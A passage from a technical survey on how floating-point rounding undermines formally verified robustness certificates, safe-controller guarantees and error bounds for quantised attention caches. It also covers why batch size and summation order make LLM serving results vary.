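A rough calculation explains this pattern. Suppose the exact lead at x′ is a tiny positive number h, which rounding turns negative, and that the exact lead grows by g per unit of distance along a straight line away from x′, where g is less than L. At distance t the lead is h + gt, and the certifier requires a lead of more than Lt, so it issues a false certificate only when t is below h/(L − g). With h = 10⁻⁶, L = 10 and g = 4, the limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A looser constant therefore reduces the distance at which false certificates can occur but doesn't eliminate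 them. Larger rounding errors allow them at greater distances, and float16 rounds 8,192 times as coarsely as float32.

These counterexamples have unusual inputs as well as tiny radii. Murray therefore ran a second search, starting from every certified test image and using radii common in research: 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.25 for images of clothing and 0.141 for colour photographs. On the digits, changing every pixel by about 1% of its range gives a distance of 0.3. The search allowed only 8-bit pixel values, so every image it considered could be stored as a normal image file. It found no counterexample for the ordinarily trained float32 networks. That does not prove the certificates correct, because the search can miss counterexamples.

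The result changed when an adversary could set the network's parameters. Murray built altered versions of the three classifiers, and the same search refuted the certificates of 24 digit images, 204 clothing images and 370 photographs. The verified program issued all of these certificates, which are correct for the network in exact arithmetic but false for the floating-point version that runs. L limits how fast the exact scores can change, but not the size of the intermediate numbers the program computes. Rounding errors grow with those numbers, so two networks with the same Lipschitz constants can have very different rounding errors.

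### Adding rounding to the check

Murray repairs the certificate in four steps:

1. **Keep the constant of the exact network,** since the floating-point network, like a quantiser, has none. A separate term covers rounding.
2. **Bound the rounding error for the whole ball,** meaning all inputs within ε of x. The certifier works through the layers using the formula below.
3. **Rule out overflow,** which the usual model of rounding does not cover. Before bounding the error of a layer, the certifier confirms that no product or sum in that layer can exceed the format's largest number for any input in the ball. This test uses the error bound from the layer before, so steps 2 and 3 advance together.
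4. **Subtract the errors from the lead.**

For step 2, suppose the exact input to a layer has length at most r and the floating-point input differs from it by at most D. The difference after the layer is then at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r + u‖b‖,

plus a minute term for results close to zero. Here |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed, u is the relative rounding error of one operation, and κ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The first term is the inherited error, stretched by the layer. The other two are new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers. The calculation starts with D = 0 and with r equal to the length of x plus ε. After each layer, r becomes ‖W‖r + ‖b‖.

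A similar formula for the final layer gives two allowances. E₁ bounds the error in the lead at x itself, and E₂ bounds it anywhere in the ball. The new check is

lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Both allowances are necessary because L applies only to exact leads. The computed lead at x may be too high by E₁, the exact lead can fall by L·ε between x and x′, and the computed lead at x′ may be too low by E₂.

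For the example network with the input (1, 1) and ε = 0.7, the formulas give these results:

| | float32 | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 3 | 3 |
| L·ε | 2.970 | 2.970 |
| E₁ + E₂ | 0.000008 | 0.066 |
| Remainder | 0.030 | −0.036 |
| Result | Certified | Not certified |

The float16 network is robust at this distance, but the certifier rejects the input because the worst-case bounds are too loose to prove it. A rejection is therefore not evidence of a fault.

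Before deployment, engineers can reduce the allowances by also running the network in float64. They measure the difference between the float32 and float64 results at x and add the small error bound of the float64 run. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case calculation at x. They can also replace the bounds r with measured sizes of the intermediate vectors, increased to cover the whole ball.

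Murray also cuts most of the time needed to compute L. The new version of Gram iteration multiplies matrices in ordinary float64, bounds the resulting error and adds that bound to the estimate, so the result is still an upper bound. Computing L for the photograph classifier takes 19.5 seconds on a laptop.

### How many certificates survive

The usual measure is verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts. Murray computed it for six networks:

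| Network's task | ε | Real arithmetic | float32, standard | float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Colour photographs | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

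Five of the six networks lose less than four percentage points in standard mode, but the photograph classifier loses more than half of its verified accuracy. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point, so the architecture is not the cause. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while L·ε depends on ε. The length of the photographs is about 207 times their ε, compared with 35 times for the characters. For the photographs, the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average L·ε.

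Precision affects how many inputs are certified far more than width does. The certifier accepts exactly the same inputs in float64 as in real arithmetic, but accepts none in float16. On the physics task, increasing the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, and using measurements recovered about four-fifths of that loss.

The new check rejected every known counterexample. A certifier that rejects everything would also pass that test, so the table is better evidence that the method is useful. The check certified nothing at the standard radii on the adversarially altered networks.

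Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier that passes bounds through the layers and can account for rounding. As supplied, ERAN's float32 mode verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore modified it to undercount float32 rounding, which makes the comparison generous to ERAN. The last two columns show how much of its own real-arithmetic result each tool kept in float32, with measurements in Murray's case:

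| Network's task | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, float32 | Kept by ERAN | Kept by Murray's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.09% | 96.73% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 49.43% | 17.49% | 35.4% | 99.4% |
| Colour photographs | 41.26% | 3.00% | 7.3% | 76.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 1.3% | 98.3% |

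ERAN limits the change to each pixel instead of the total distance, and Murray chose limits that fit inside the ball, so ERAN had the easier task. But all five networks were trained with a method that rewards a small Lipschitz constant, which favours Murray's certifier. ERAN's better real-arithmetic result on photographs shows that its bounds can be tighter when rounding is ignored. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 on a data-centre GPU. These times exclude the one-off calculation of L.

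### What Rocq has checked and what runs

The Rocq proofs cover every numbered result in Murray's paper, including the new check and the float64 version of Gram iteration. They rely on 16 axioms. Six come from Rocq's standard library, and the other ten were added for the spectral norm. One of these ten is that the function exists, and the other nine are standard properties, such as the triangle inequality. All 16 axioms are uncontroversial mathematics, and none concerns neural networks or rounding.

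The unproved Python program that issues the certificates has about 2,000 lines. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the outputs of the verified Dafny program on the three image classifiers, which is a strong conformance test. The new rounding terms have no verified program to compare against, and Murray checked them by reading the code. Murray wrote both the Rocq proofs and the Python with an AI coding tool, then audited the key definitions and main theorem statements by hand. It would be accurate to say that Rocq has verified the method and that people have tested and reviewed the program.

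The network must also run as the theorem assumes. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activations involve no rounding, such as ReLU, and requires arithmetic that rounds to the nearest value and handles numbers close to zero normally. TensorFlow breaks the last condition in float32 by replacing extremely small results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a simple NumPy program instead. An appendix extends the method to TensorFlow's behaviour with slightly larger allowances, but Rocq has not checked this extension. The error bound holds for any order of addition, although the Rocq proof fixes one order. The theory does not cover fused GPU kernels or low-precision accelerators.

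### Does the gap matter in practice?

One reading of these experiments is that rounding rarely invalidates a certificate for an ordinary network. The search at standard radii found no counterexample among the test images, and on five of the six networks almost all the certificates still hold after a worst-case allowance for rounding. For those certificates, the theorem rules out a rounding failure if the program and its execution match the theorem's assumptions.

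The other reading is that a certifier that ignores rounding gives no warning when rounding matters. The verified program used the same test to certify the ordinary and the altered networks, and nothing in its output showed which certificates were false. The photograph classifier lies between these cases. In real arithmetic, 46.12% of its test images pass the check, but only 32.95% pass in float32 with measurements. For the roughly 13% of images that pass only in real arithmetic, Murray has neither a valid certificate nor a counterexample.

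The first reading is reasonable for a float32 network that its users trained themselves, as long as they present it as an experimental finding. It does not protect someone who downloads a network from a stranger and uses the certifier to decide whether to trust it. Jia and Rinard, and Tobler and colleagues, both warn about this situation. The first reading also does not extend to float16, where the counterexamples are larger and the repaired check certifies nothing. Where the repaired check applies, it takes only milliseconds, so there is little reason to rely on the first reading.

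### Controllers that must stay safe indefinitely

Unlike an image classifier, a network that controls a vehicle acts repeatedly, and each small error changes the situation in which it acts next. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) studies guarantees that such a system will remain safe indefinitely.

These guarantees usually start from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions proved safe in real arithmetic. Suppose a robot can only move towards a wall, and the rule permits any speed that would not take it past the wall before its next decision. In real arithmetic, this rule prevents collisions. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and an error that makes the speed slightly positive causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because further errors can still push the robot forward little by little. If the robot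 can also reverse, it can correct the error.

Teuber and colleagues test for this problem before they examine any network. They describe control as a game in which the controller chooses a permitted action and an opponent then adds an error of at most δ. The envelope is robust if the controller always has an action that stays safe whatever error the opponent adds. They then use a network verifier to prove that the network's own choices remain safe with errors of up to δ. Finally, the tool Daisy generates fixed-point code, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed number of binary places, and keeps the code's rounding error within δ.

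This reverses the order of Murray's calculation, which starts with a number format and derives the margin needed for rounding error. Fixing δ first lets engineers choose a smaller format. For the robot, a proof showed that an error of 0.25 was safe. The generated code then needed at most 17 bits per number and ran in 30 machine cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

The method exposed a fault in an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Earlier work had proved the system's envelope safe in real arithmetic, but the proof allowed the car to rely on braking at exactly its maximum rate, so slightly weaker braking could break the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new version safe and robust, and verified a network with more than 12,000 parameters for errors of up to 1.0 in its chosen acceleration. Allowing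 for errors increased the verification time from about two minutes to nine. They also verified two networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, which needed 42 bits in a uniform fixed-point format.

The generated code still depends on several trusted parts. Daisy cannot handle the loops in a typical network, so one script expands them beforehand and another restores them afterwards. A separate compiler then turns the result into hardware. The network verifier relies on nnenum, which Murray lists among the tools that assume real arithmetic in their own calculations. The proof that the generated controller allows for its own rounding therefore depends on a tool that does not account for rounding in its own work.

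## Attention with a quantised cache: one bound followed into a GPU kernel

A serving engine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) puts its size at roughly 17 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 128,000-token text. Storing the cache as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers saves nearly half of that.

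Engineers usually check such a cache on benchmarks before deployment, which measures the average loss of quality but doesn't show when the cache damages a particular answer. In *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute a bound on the damage at every attention step while the model runs. They also publish a formula that turned out to be false, its replacement, a Lean project, and several cases in which the code broke an assumption of the theory.

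### From a stored key to the attention output

Let r be the stored key minus the exact key, and let q be the query. The error in the attention score is then

ε = q · r / √d.

In the two-token example from the first section, the query was (1, 1, 1, 1) and the scores were 2 and 1. Suppose quantisation raises every entry of the first key by 0.05 and lowers every entry of the second by 0.05. The score errors are 0.1 and −0.1, since 4 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.1, so the scores become 2.1 and 0.9. The attention weights move from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.769 and 0.231. The total variation between the old and new weights is 0.0375.

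Write vₜ for the value of token t. If the weights change from p to p̃, the output changes by the sum of (p̃ₜ − pₜ)vₜ over all tokens t. The absolute differences between the weights add up to twice the total variation, so

change in output ≤ 2 × total variation × length of the longest value.

With the values 10 and 20, the output moves from 12.69 to 12.31, a change of about 0.37. The bound is 2 × 0.0375 × 20 = 1.5. If the program also quantises the values, the bound grows by their average error under the new weights.

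The serving program cannot compute the total variation directly, because that would require the exact keys. It can compute a limit cₜ on the size of each score error, and then needs a formula that turns these limits into a bound on the total variation. The limits must depend on the current input, because attention has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. *Fine-Grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens et al.) uses a similar approach for image classifiers, with bounds that depend on the weight matrices and the unperturbed input.

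### A plausible formula that was false

Softmax ignores any change that raises all the scores equally, so only the differences between score errors matter. Wei and colleagues' first formula tried to use this fact. Let c̄ be the average of the limits under the weights p̃, and c_max the largest limit. The claim was that the total variation is at most

½ e^(2c_max) · ( Σ p̃ₜ|cₜ − c̄| + c̄(e^(c_max) − 1) ).

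The first term in the brackets is zero when all the limits are equal, but the errors can still differ, because one can be positive and another negative.

A two-token example refutes the formula. Let the weights p̃ be (½, ½), the limits (0.1, 0.1) and the actual errors (0.1, −0.1). Removing the errors changes the weights to 0.4502 and 0.5498, so the true total variation is 0.0498. The formula gives ½ × 1.2214 × 0.1 × 0.1052 = 0.0064, which is nearly eight times too small.

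The formula had passed 32,256 earlier checks because each check averaged the total variation and the bound over a batch of queries before comparing them, and averaging can hide a violation in a single query.

### The replacement and its proof

The new bound uses one quantity, the average of e^(cₜ) under the weights that the program already has:

A = Σ p̃ₜ e^(cₜ), and total variation ≤ ½(A² − 1).

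The proof takes four steps.

1. Removing the errors from the scores gives the exact weights, pₜ = p̃ₜ e^(−εₜ)/Z, where Z = Σ p̃ₜ e^(−εₜ) makes them sum to one.
2. Since −εₜ is at most cₜ, Z is at most A. Since −εₜ is at least −cₜ, Z is at least Σ p̃ₜ e^(−cₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this last sum multiplied by A is at least 1, so Z is at least 1/A.
3. The ratio pₜ/p̃ₜ = e^(−εₜ)/Z therefore lies between 1/(A e^(cₜ)) and A e^(cₜ). A number between 1/x and x differs from 1 by at most x − 1, so |pₜ − p̃ₜ| ≤ p̃ₜ(A e^(cₜ) − 1).
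4. Adding this up over all tokens gives A × A − 1, and the total variation is half the sum on the left.

In the counterexample, A is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so the bound is ½(1.2214 − 1) = 0.111. This is a little more than twice the true value of 0.0498.

A is easy to compute inside a GPU kernel because, like the output, it is an average under the attention weights. The FlashAttention example kept a running total of the weights, which ended at 1.368. If those scores come from stored keys with error limits of 0.1, the kernel keeps a second total with each token's term multiplied by e^0.1. That total ends at 1.512, so A = 1.512/1.368 = 1.105. When a kernel splits a long text into parts, it can merge their values of A the same way it merges their outputs.

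### Two ways to limit the score errors

The first method works with any quantiser that leaves a full-sized key for every token. The program computes r when it writes a key to the cache, while it still has the exact key. It divides r into 16 bands of neighbouring entries and stores the Euclidean length of each band. When a query arrives, the program divides it into the same bands, multiplies each band's length by the corresponding stored length, adds the products and divides by √d. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the result is a valid limit for any query.

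The first key in the example has r = (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), split into two bands of two entries. Each band of r has length 0.0707 and each band of the query has length 1.414, so the limit is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, which equals the actual error. If r were (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05), the actual error would be 0, but the limit would still be 0.1. The lengths don't record the signs, so the method cannot detect that errors cancel.

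Many models also rotate pairs of entries in each key and query by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotation does not change the length of a band, so the stored lengths remain valid at every position. These lengths take up 32 bytes per token and head, an eighth as much as a 16-bit key with 128 entries.

The second method needs no stored lengths, but it requires dithered rounding, here with a random offset ξ between −½ and ½ that the program subtracts when it reads the number back:

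x̂ = s · (round(x/s + ξ) − ξ).

The error is then spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, whatever x is. Errors in different entries are independent, so they tend to cancel in the dot product. The score error has variance

ς² = (1/d) Σ qᵢ² sᵢ²/12,

where i runs over the entries of the key. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score error among S tokens is at most √(2ς² ln(2S/δ)).

Suppose every query entry is 1, d is 128 and s is 0.02. In the worst case, all 128 rounding errors are 0.01 with the same sign, which gives a score error of 0.113. For the probabilistic limit, suppose the text has 8,192 tokens and the operator accepts a 1% chance of failure per request. Dividing that 1% among 28 layers, 28 heads and 256 generated tokens leaves δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each attention step, which gives a limit of 0.042. With these two limits, ½(A² − 1) is 0.127 in the worst case and 0.044 with dither.

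### What the code did to the assumptions

The dither theorem assumes that no entry leaves the range of the storage format. The offset can add ½ before rounding, so the program divides the largest absolute value in each block by 126.5 to get s. This keeps the number it rounds from exceeding 127. A few entries with extreme values stay in 16-bit format and are excluded from this calculation.

The theorem also uses a single number s for writing and reading. When the program quantised with a 32-bit scale but stored a 16-bit copy of it, Wei and colleagues counted 1,639 violations of the s/2 limit. The 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so the copy can differ from s by a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%. Reading a number back multiplies this difference by the stored integer. For an integer of 127, the extra error can reach

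127 × 2⁻¹¹ × s ≈ 0.062 s.

For example, a scale s of 0.0156326 becomes 0.0156250 in 16-bit format. Multiplying by 127 then gives 1.98438 instead of 1.98534, a difference of 0.00097, or 0.062 s. If ordinary rounding has already caused an error of s/2 in the same direction, the total error is 0.562 s, about 12% more than the theorem allows.

Quantising with the 16-bit copy itself fixes the mistake. This could raise the largest quotient from 126.5 to about 126.56, which still rounds to at most 127 after the offset. A Lean proof about real numbers would not have exposed the mistake, because the formal model has only one s.

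Calver avoids the problem by storing the keys' scales as 32-bit numbers. The scales and their 32-bit offsets add 64 bytes to the 128 bytes of 8-bit integers for each key.

The band lengths in the first method have a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues store them in 16-bit format and do not describe rounding them upwards. If a length rounds down, the limit computed from it can be slightly too small, so a strict guarantee needs upward rounding or a small allowance for the error.

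Dithered rounding also requires the reading code to use the same random offset as the writing code. An early GPU kernel used a different random number generator for reading, and a conformance test caught the mismatch. With unrelated offsets, the error can approach 1.5 times s. The final version computes each offset from the number's position in the cache, so both sides get the same one. The generator is deterministic, so treating the offsets as truly random is a further assumption.

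SGLang, the open-source serving engine that Wei and colleagues modified, already had an 8-bit cache. The dither theorem does not apply to that cache because it rounds deterministically. Equal inputs always get equal errors, which can add up instead of cancelling. The researchers therefore had to write their own cache. They also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the error averages zero. This method needs no offset when the cache is read, but its errors vary more than those of dithered rounding, and the resulting bound never fell below the threshold of 0.2 in their tests.

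The hardest assumption to satisfy is that queries are independent of the random offsets. This holds when the text is fixed in advance, because a query in layer 5, for example, then depends on the offsets in layers 1 to 4 but not on those in the layer-5 cache it reads. When the model generates freely, the offsets in every layer influence which token it chooses, and that token produces the next queries in every layer. Queries can then depend on the errors the theorem is supposed to bound. No violation appeared in 1,000 freely generated texts, which Wei and colleagues describe as "validation, not proof". The worst-case bound from band lengths holds for every query, so it does not need this assumption.

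Two further mistakes were in the surrounding program. An earlier version did not divide the failure probability among layers and generated tokens, so its certificates were too easy to obtain. Correcting this lowered the share of attention steps certified in one model from 86.6% to 81.2%. The program can also replace compressed keys with exact copies when the bound is too high, but at first it never filled the memory reserved for those copies. It so replaced keys with zeros, and the model's score on a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks fell to 2.0. With the copies in place, the score was 78.83, the same as without any replacement.

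### Which parts Lean has checked

The Lean project has four main theorems and 30 supporting lemmas. None of the proofs contains `sorry` or uses an axiom outside Lean's standard three. An appendix prints the statements directly from Lean, which prevents copying errors. The four theorems cover only parts of the argument:

| Step | What Lean checked | What remains outside Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting score errors with band lengths | Nothing | The written proof, and the rounding of stored lengths |
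| Bounding the total variation | The bound ½(A² − 1), for real numbers | Rounding when the program computes A |
| Limiting score errors with dither | sinh x ≤ x · e^(x²/6) for x ≥ 0 | The even spread and independence of the errors, and the limit derived from them |
| Dividing the failure probability | If n events each have probability at most δ′, the chance that any occurs is at most nδ′ | Whether each attention step keeps to its share |
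| Computing A block by block | Adding by block gives the same sum as adding by token, if the limits are equal within a block | The GPU kernel that does the adding |

Two of the theorems state less than their names suggest. The "uniform dither" theorem is an inequality for one real number and involves neither rounding nor probability. The theorem labelled a "refinement" between the proof and the GPU kernel only regroups a finite sum of real numbers. Some supporting lemmas are unrelated to attention, including one about deleting an item from two synchronised copies of a data store.

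The Lean proof is valuable for the most important theorem, the bound ½(A² − 1), because an earlier version of that theorem was false. The proof does not establish that the limits cₜ are correct or that the GPU kernel computes A from them. Wei and colleagues say so, and rely on tests to check the kernel's computation. They did not release their changes to SGLang, so outside reviewers cannot compare that code with the formula.

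### Where the bound becomes vacuous

If every token has the same limit c, the bound ½(A² − 1) reaches 1 and becomes vacuous when e^(2c) = 3, or c ≈ 0.55. In the example with d = 128, the worst-case limit for 8-bit storage was 0.113. With 4-bit storage, the same range has 15 steps instead of 255, so each step is 17 times as large. The limit rises to 1.92 and the bound to about 23.

In the experiments, the worst-case bound was typically about 30 times the true total variation for 8-bit quantisers. Wei and colleagues report a factor of 1,289 for the 4-bit case. The bound is vacuous for formats with one to four bits, though a summary that recorded more than band lengths might give a tighter bound.

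One token can also make the bound too large to be useful. Suppose a token has 1% of the attention weight and an error limit of 6, and the other tokens have no error. Since e^6 is about 403, A is about 5 and the bound is about 12. Error limits this large occur because a few entries in some keys are extremely large. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the highest bound was about 160 when four pairs of these entries were kept in 16-bit format. Keeping 16 pairs reduced it to 0.086, but also reduced the memory saving from 42.7% to 24.1%.

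The dithered 8-bit cache did better than the worst-case method but left many steps uncertified. Wei and colleagues set thresholds of 0.2 for the total variation and 0.05 for the error from the values. Both bounds stayed below their thresholds in 54% to 81% of steps across three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, but in only 26% to 30% of steps for a model with 72 billion. A step uncertified at these thresholds may still be harmless.

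Wei and colleagues also use bounds above 1 as a warning score. In one experiment, a crude 8-bit floating-point cache reduced a model's score on six difficult tasks from 79.3 to 22.8. When the program restored exact keys wherever the worst-case bound exceeded 5, the score rose to 79.7. This is useful in practice, but a threshold of 5 guarantees nothing about total variation, so it would be wrong to call the restored system certified.

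### An earlier certificate with different strengths

Calver's system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the GPU and the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory. It rounds deterministically and limits each score error by the worst case, with no assumption about the queries. If Δ is the largest of these limits, Calver proves that the total variation is at most

tanh(Δ) = (e^(2Δ) − 1)/(e^(2Δ) + 1).

This formula uses only the largest limit, while ½(A² − 1) gives less influence to tokens with little attention weight. Neither is always better. When every token has the same limit, ½(A² − 1) equals (e^(2Δ) − 1)/2, and tanh(Δ) is smaller because it equals (e^(2Δ) − 1)/(e^(2Δ) + 1), which has a larger denominator. The table compares them on the earlier example and on a case with unequal limits.

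| Limits on the score errors | tanh(Δ) | ½(A² − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.113 for every token (worst case) | 0.113 | 0.127 |
| 0.042 for every token (dither) | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 for a token with weight 0.9, 1 for a token with weight 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.302 |

In the first two rows, the improvement comes entirely from dither, not the new formula. In Wei and colleagues' main comparison, their certificate covered 54% to 81% of steps and the tanh certificate 12% to 52%, but the comparison changed both the formula and the kind of limit, so it does not show how much each contributed. The tanh certificate also gives a stronger guarantee, because Wei and colleagues' certificate has a failure probability and relies on the assumption about queries. They write in their introduction that the tanh bound permits no compression at thresholds up to 0.2, but their own figures of 12% to 52% contradict this.

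Wei and colleagues restored exact keys whenever the bound exceeded 0.99. When both formulas used limits from band lengths, the program had to move less exact data with tanh than with ½(A² − 1). For the crude 8-bit floating-point cache, it had to move 12.1 gibibytes with tanh and 30.8 with ½(A² − 1). For an integer cache, the figures were 5.3 and 27.3. Task scores were about the same with either formula.

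When all the score errors have the same limit Δ, a tighter bound than tanh(Δ) is available. A companion paper, *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), bounds the total variation by tanh(w/4), where w is the largest score error minus the smallest. Errors between −Δ and Δ have a spread of at most 2Δ, so the total variation is at most tanh(Δ/2). For the two-token counterexample this gives 0.04996, just above the true value of 0.04983. Calver calls tanh(Δ) tight, but it is about twice as large as necessary when Δ is small. The proof allows one token's weight to grow by a factor of e^(2Δ) while another's shrinks by the same factor, which would change the ratio between them by a factor of e^(4Δ). Errors within ±Δ can change that ratio by at most e^(2Δ), so the bound is sound but looser than it needs to be.

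Calver's complete system does not depend on tanh(Δ) alone. It first estimates which blocks of tokens have the most attention weight and fetches their exact keys from ordinary memory. Only the remaining tokens contribute key errors. If those tokens have an estimated share α of the attention weight, the change in the output due to key errors is at most

2 · e^(2Δ) · α · (e^(2Δ) − 1) × length of the longest value.

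With Δ = 0.18 and α = 0.005, the bound is about 0.006 times the length of the longest value. Applying tanh(Δ) to all the tokens would give 0.36 times that length. The program limits how many blocks it fetches, so α can exceed 0.005, but the bound uses the share actually achieved. If certain checks fail, the program recomputes attention with the exact keys and values, using the same routine as an ordinary uncompressed system.

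With this protection, Calver measured 2.7 to 4.8 times the usual time per generated token, and the originals take up as much ordinary memory as an uncompressed cache would take on the GPU. Wei and colleagues' cache held 1.88 times as many tokens in the same GPU memory and ran at 75% to 82% of normal throughput in their main serving test. Their figures do not include restoring exact keys, which also requires a copy of the originals.

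Wei and colleagues also compared their complete system with Calver's on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a version of Calver's system that they had rebuilt from Calver's paper. Perplexity rose by 0.006 with the rebuilt system and by 0.012 with their own, and the two tied on seven retrieval and reasoning tasks. Wei and colleagues stated that no public code existed for Calver's system, although Calver's paper links to a repository.

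### From one attention step to the model's answer

Even a correct bound on total variation covers only one head in one layer at one step. A small change in the attention weights can still change the next word if two candidates have almost equal scores, whereas moving all the attention from one token to another leaves the head's output unchanged if both tokens have the same value.

Wei and colleagues tested the second possibility with KIVI, a 2-bit quantiser, on the task of finding a fact hidden in a long text. With KIVI in every layer, 21.9% of attention steps had a true total variation above 0.2, yet the model answered 95.8% of the prompts correctly. They then applied KIVI to one layer at a time and left the other 27 exact. Accuracy was 100% whichever layer was quantised.

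They conclude that failures come from errors accumulating across layers. The evidence for this is thin, since 95.8% means one failure in 24 prompts, and they did not test groups of layers. The experiment does show that a large error in one layer need not change the answer, so a bound on a single step can be far too strict as a test of task quality.

Calver is designed so that every attention step either has a bound on its quantisation error or uses the exact calculation. Even so, with texts of 8,000 tokens, its accuracy on a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks was 6.9 percentage points lower than with an uncompressed cache. Most of the loss came from the 4-bit values, and using 16-bit values reduced the gap to 0.4 points. The bounds included the error from the values but did not limit its effect on the final answers.

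Adding up the bounds for separate layers does not solve the problem. In the companion paper, Wei and colleagues did this for a 43-layer model and obtained 36.3, a total they call vacuous. They point out that it does not bound the model's output, because each layer has its own attention weights and no theorem connects them across layers.

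## How hardware, libraries and the order of operations change the result

Two servers with the same weights can return different answers to the same text, and so can a single server at busy and quiet hours. This can happen without a bug because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and software libraries set that order for speed. A certificate that is correct for one order can therefore be false for another.

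### Three numbers with two sums

The first section's example of adding 1 twice to 2²⁴ in float32 also works in double precision (float64) starting from 2⁵³, where the next values up are 2 apart. A program that adds the 1s one at a time returns 2⁵³, while one that first adds them to each other returns the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2.

Some verifiers protect their own calculations with rounded interval arithmetic. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact result always stays inside the interval. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares the orders:

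| Order | Result in double precision | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

When the 1s are added to 2⁵³ one at a time, the first addition gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. The second moves the endpoints to 2⁵³ + 1 and 2⁵³ + 3, which round outwards to 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. When the 1s are added together first, nothing needs rounding and the interval is a single point.

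Both intervals contain the exact sum. Adding the 1s first gives an interval that contains only that sum, so it excludes 2⁵³, the result of adding the 1s one at a time. A verifier that adds the 1s first would therefore prove that the sum is greater than 2⁵³, even though a program that adds them one at a time violates that property.

### Why the order changes

A library divides work among a GPU's many cores to keep them busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a routine that sums rows of four numbers on two cores. If there is one row, each core takes half of it and the routine computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and sums each one from left to right. The row 2⁵³, 0, 1, 1 therefore sums to 2⁵³ + 2 when it is the only row, but to 2⁵³ when there are three others.

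A serving engine processes requests from different users together, as rows in one batch. The batch size depends on how busy the engine is, so one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies variation in the number of inputs processed together as the main reason why language model services give varying answers. A more common explanation is the unpredictable timing of parallel threads, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of it. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the routines a language model uses to generate text normally add numbers in an order that does not depend on timing. On a GPU, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave identical results. But multiplying one row of a matrix alone, and then as one of 2,048 rows, gave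 results up to 1,669 apart. The difference is that large because individual products reach a million and mostly cancel, but it is less than a millionth of the sum of the products' absolute values.

Several other choices have the same effect:

- **Caching.** Suppose an attention routine works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks and two blocks. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four, so the grouping of the additions changes.
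- **The algorithm.** Libraries can compute a convolution in several ways that are equal in real arithmetic. Manino and colleagues note that the rounding errors differ between them.
- **Fused operations.** Some processors multiply and add in one step and round only once. With three decimal digits, 1.23 × 1.23 rounds to 1.51, and subtracting 1.51 leaves 0. A fused step returns 0.0029.
- **The number of GPUs.** When several GPUs share a layer, the engine has to add their partial results, and a different number of GPUs means a different grouping.

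A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if each sub-network accepts a limited number of tokens, other users' requests can determine which sub-networks a token reaches. The deployed code then computes a different function, and an allowance for rounding does not cover the change.

### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked the most likely next token. It still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City".

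In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches, with 512 output tokens each. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

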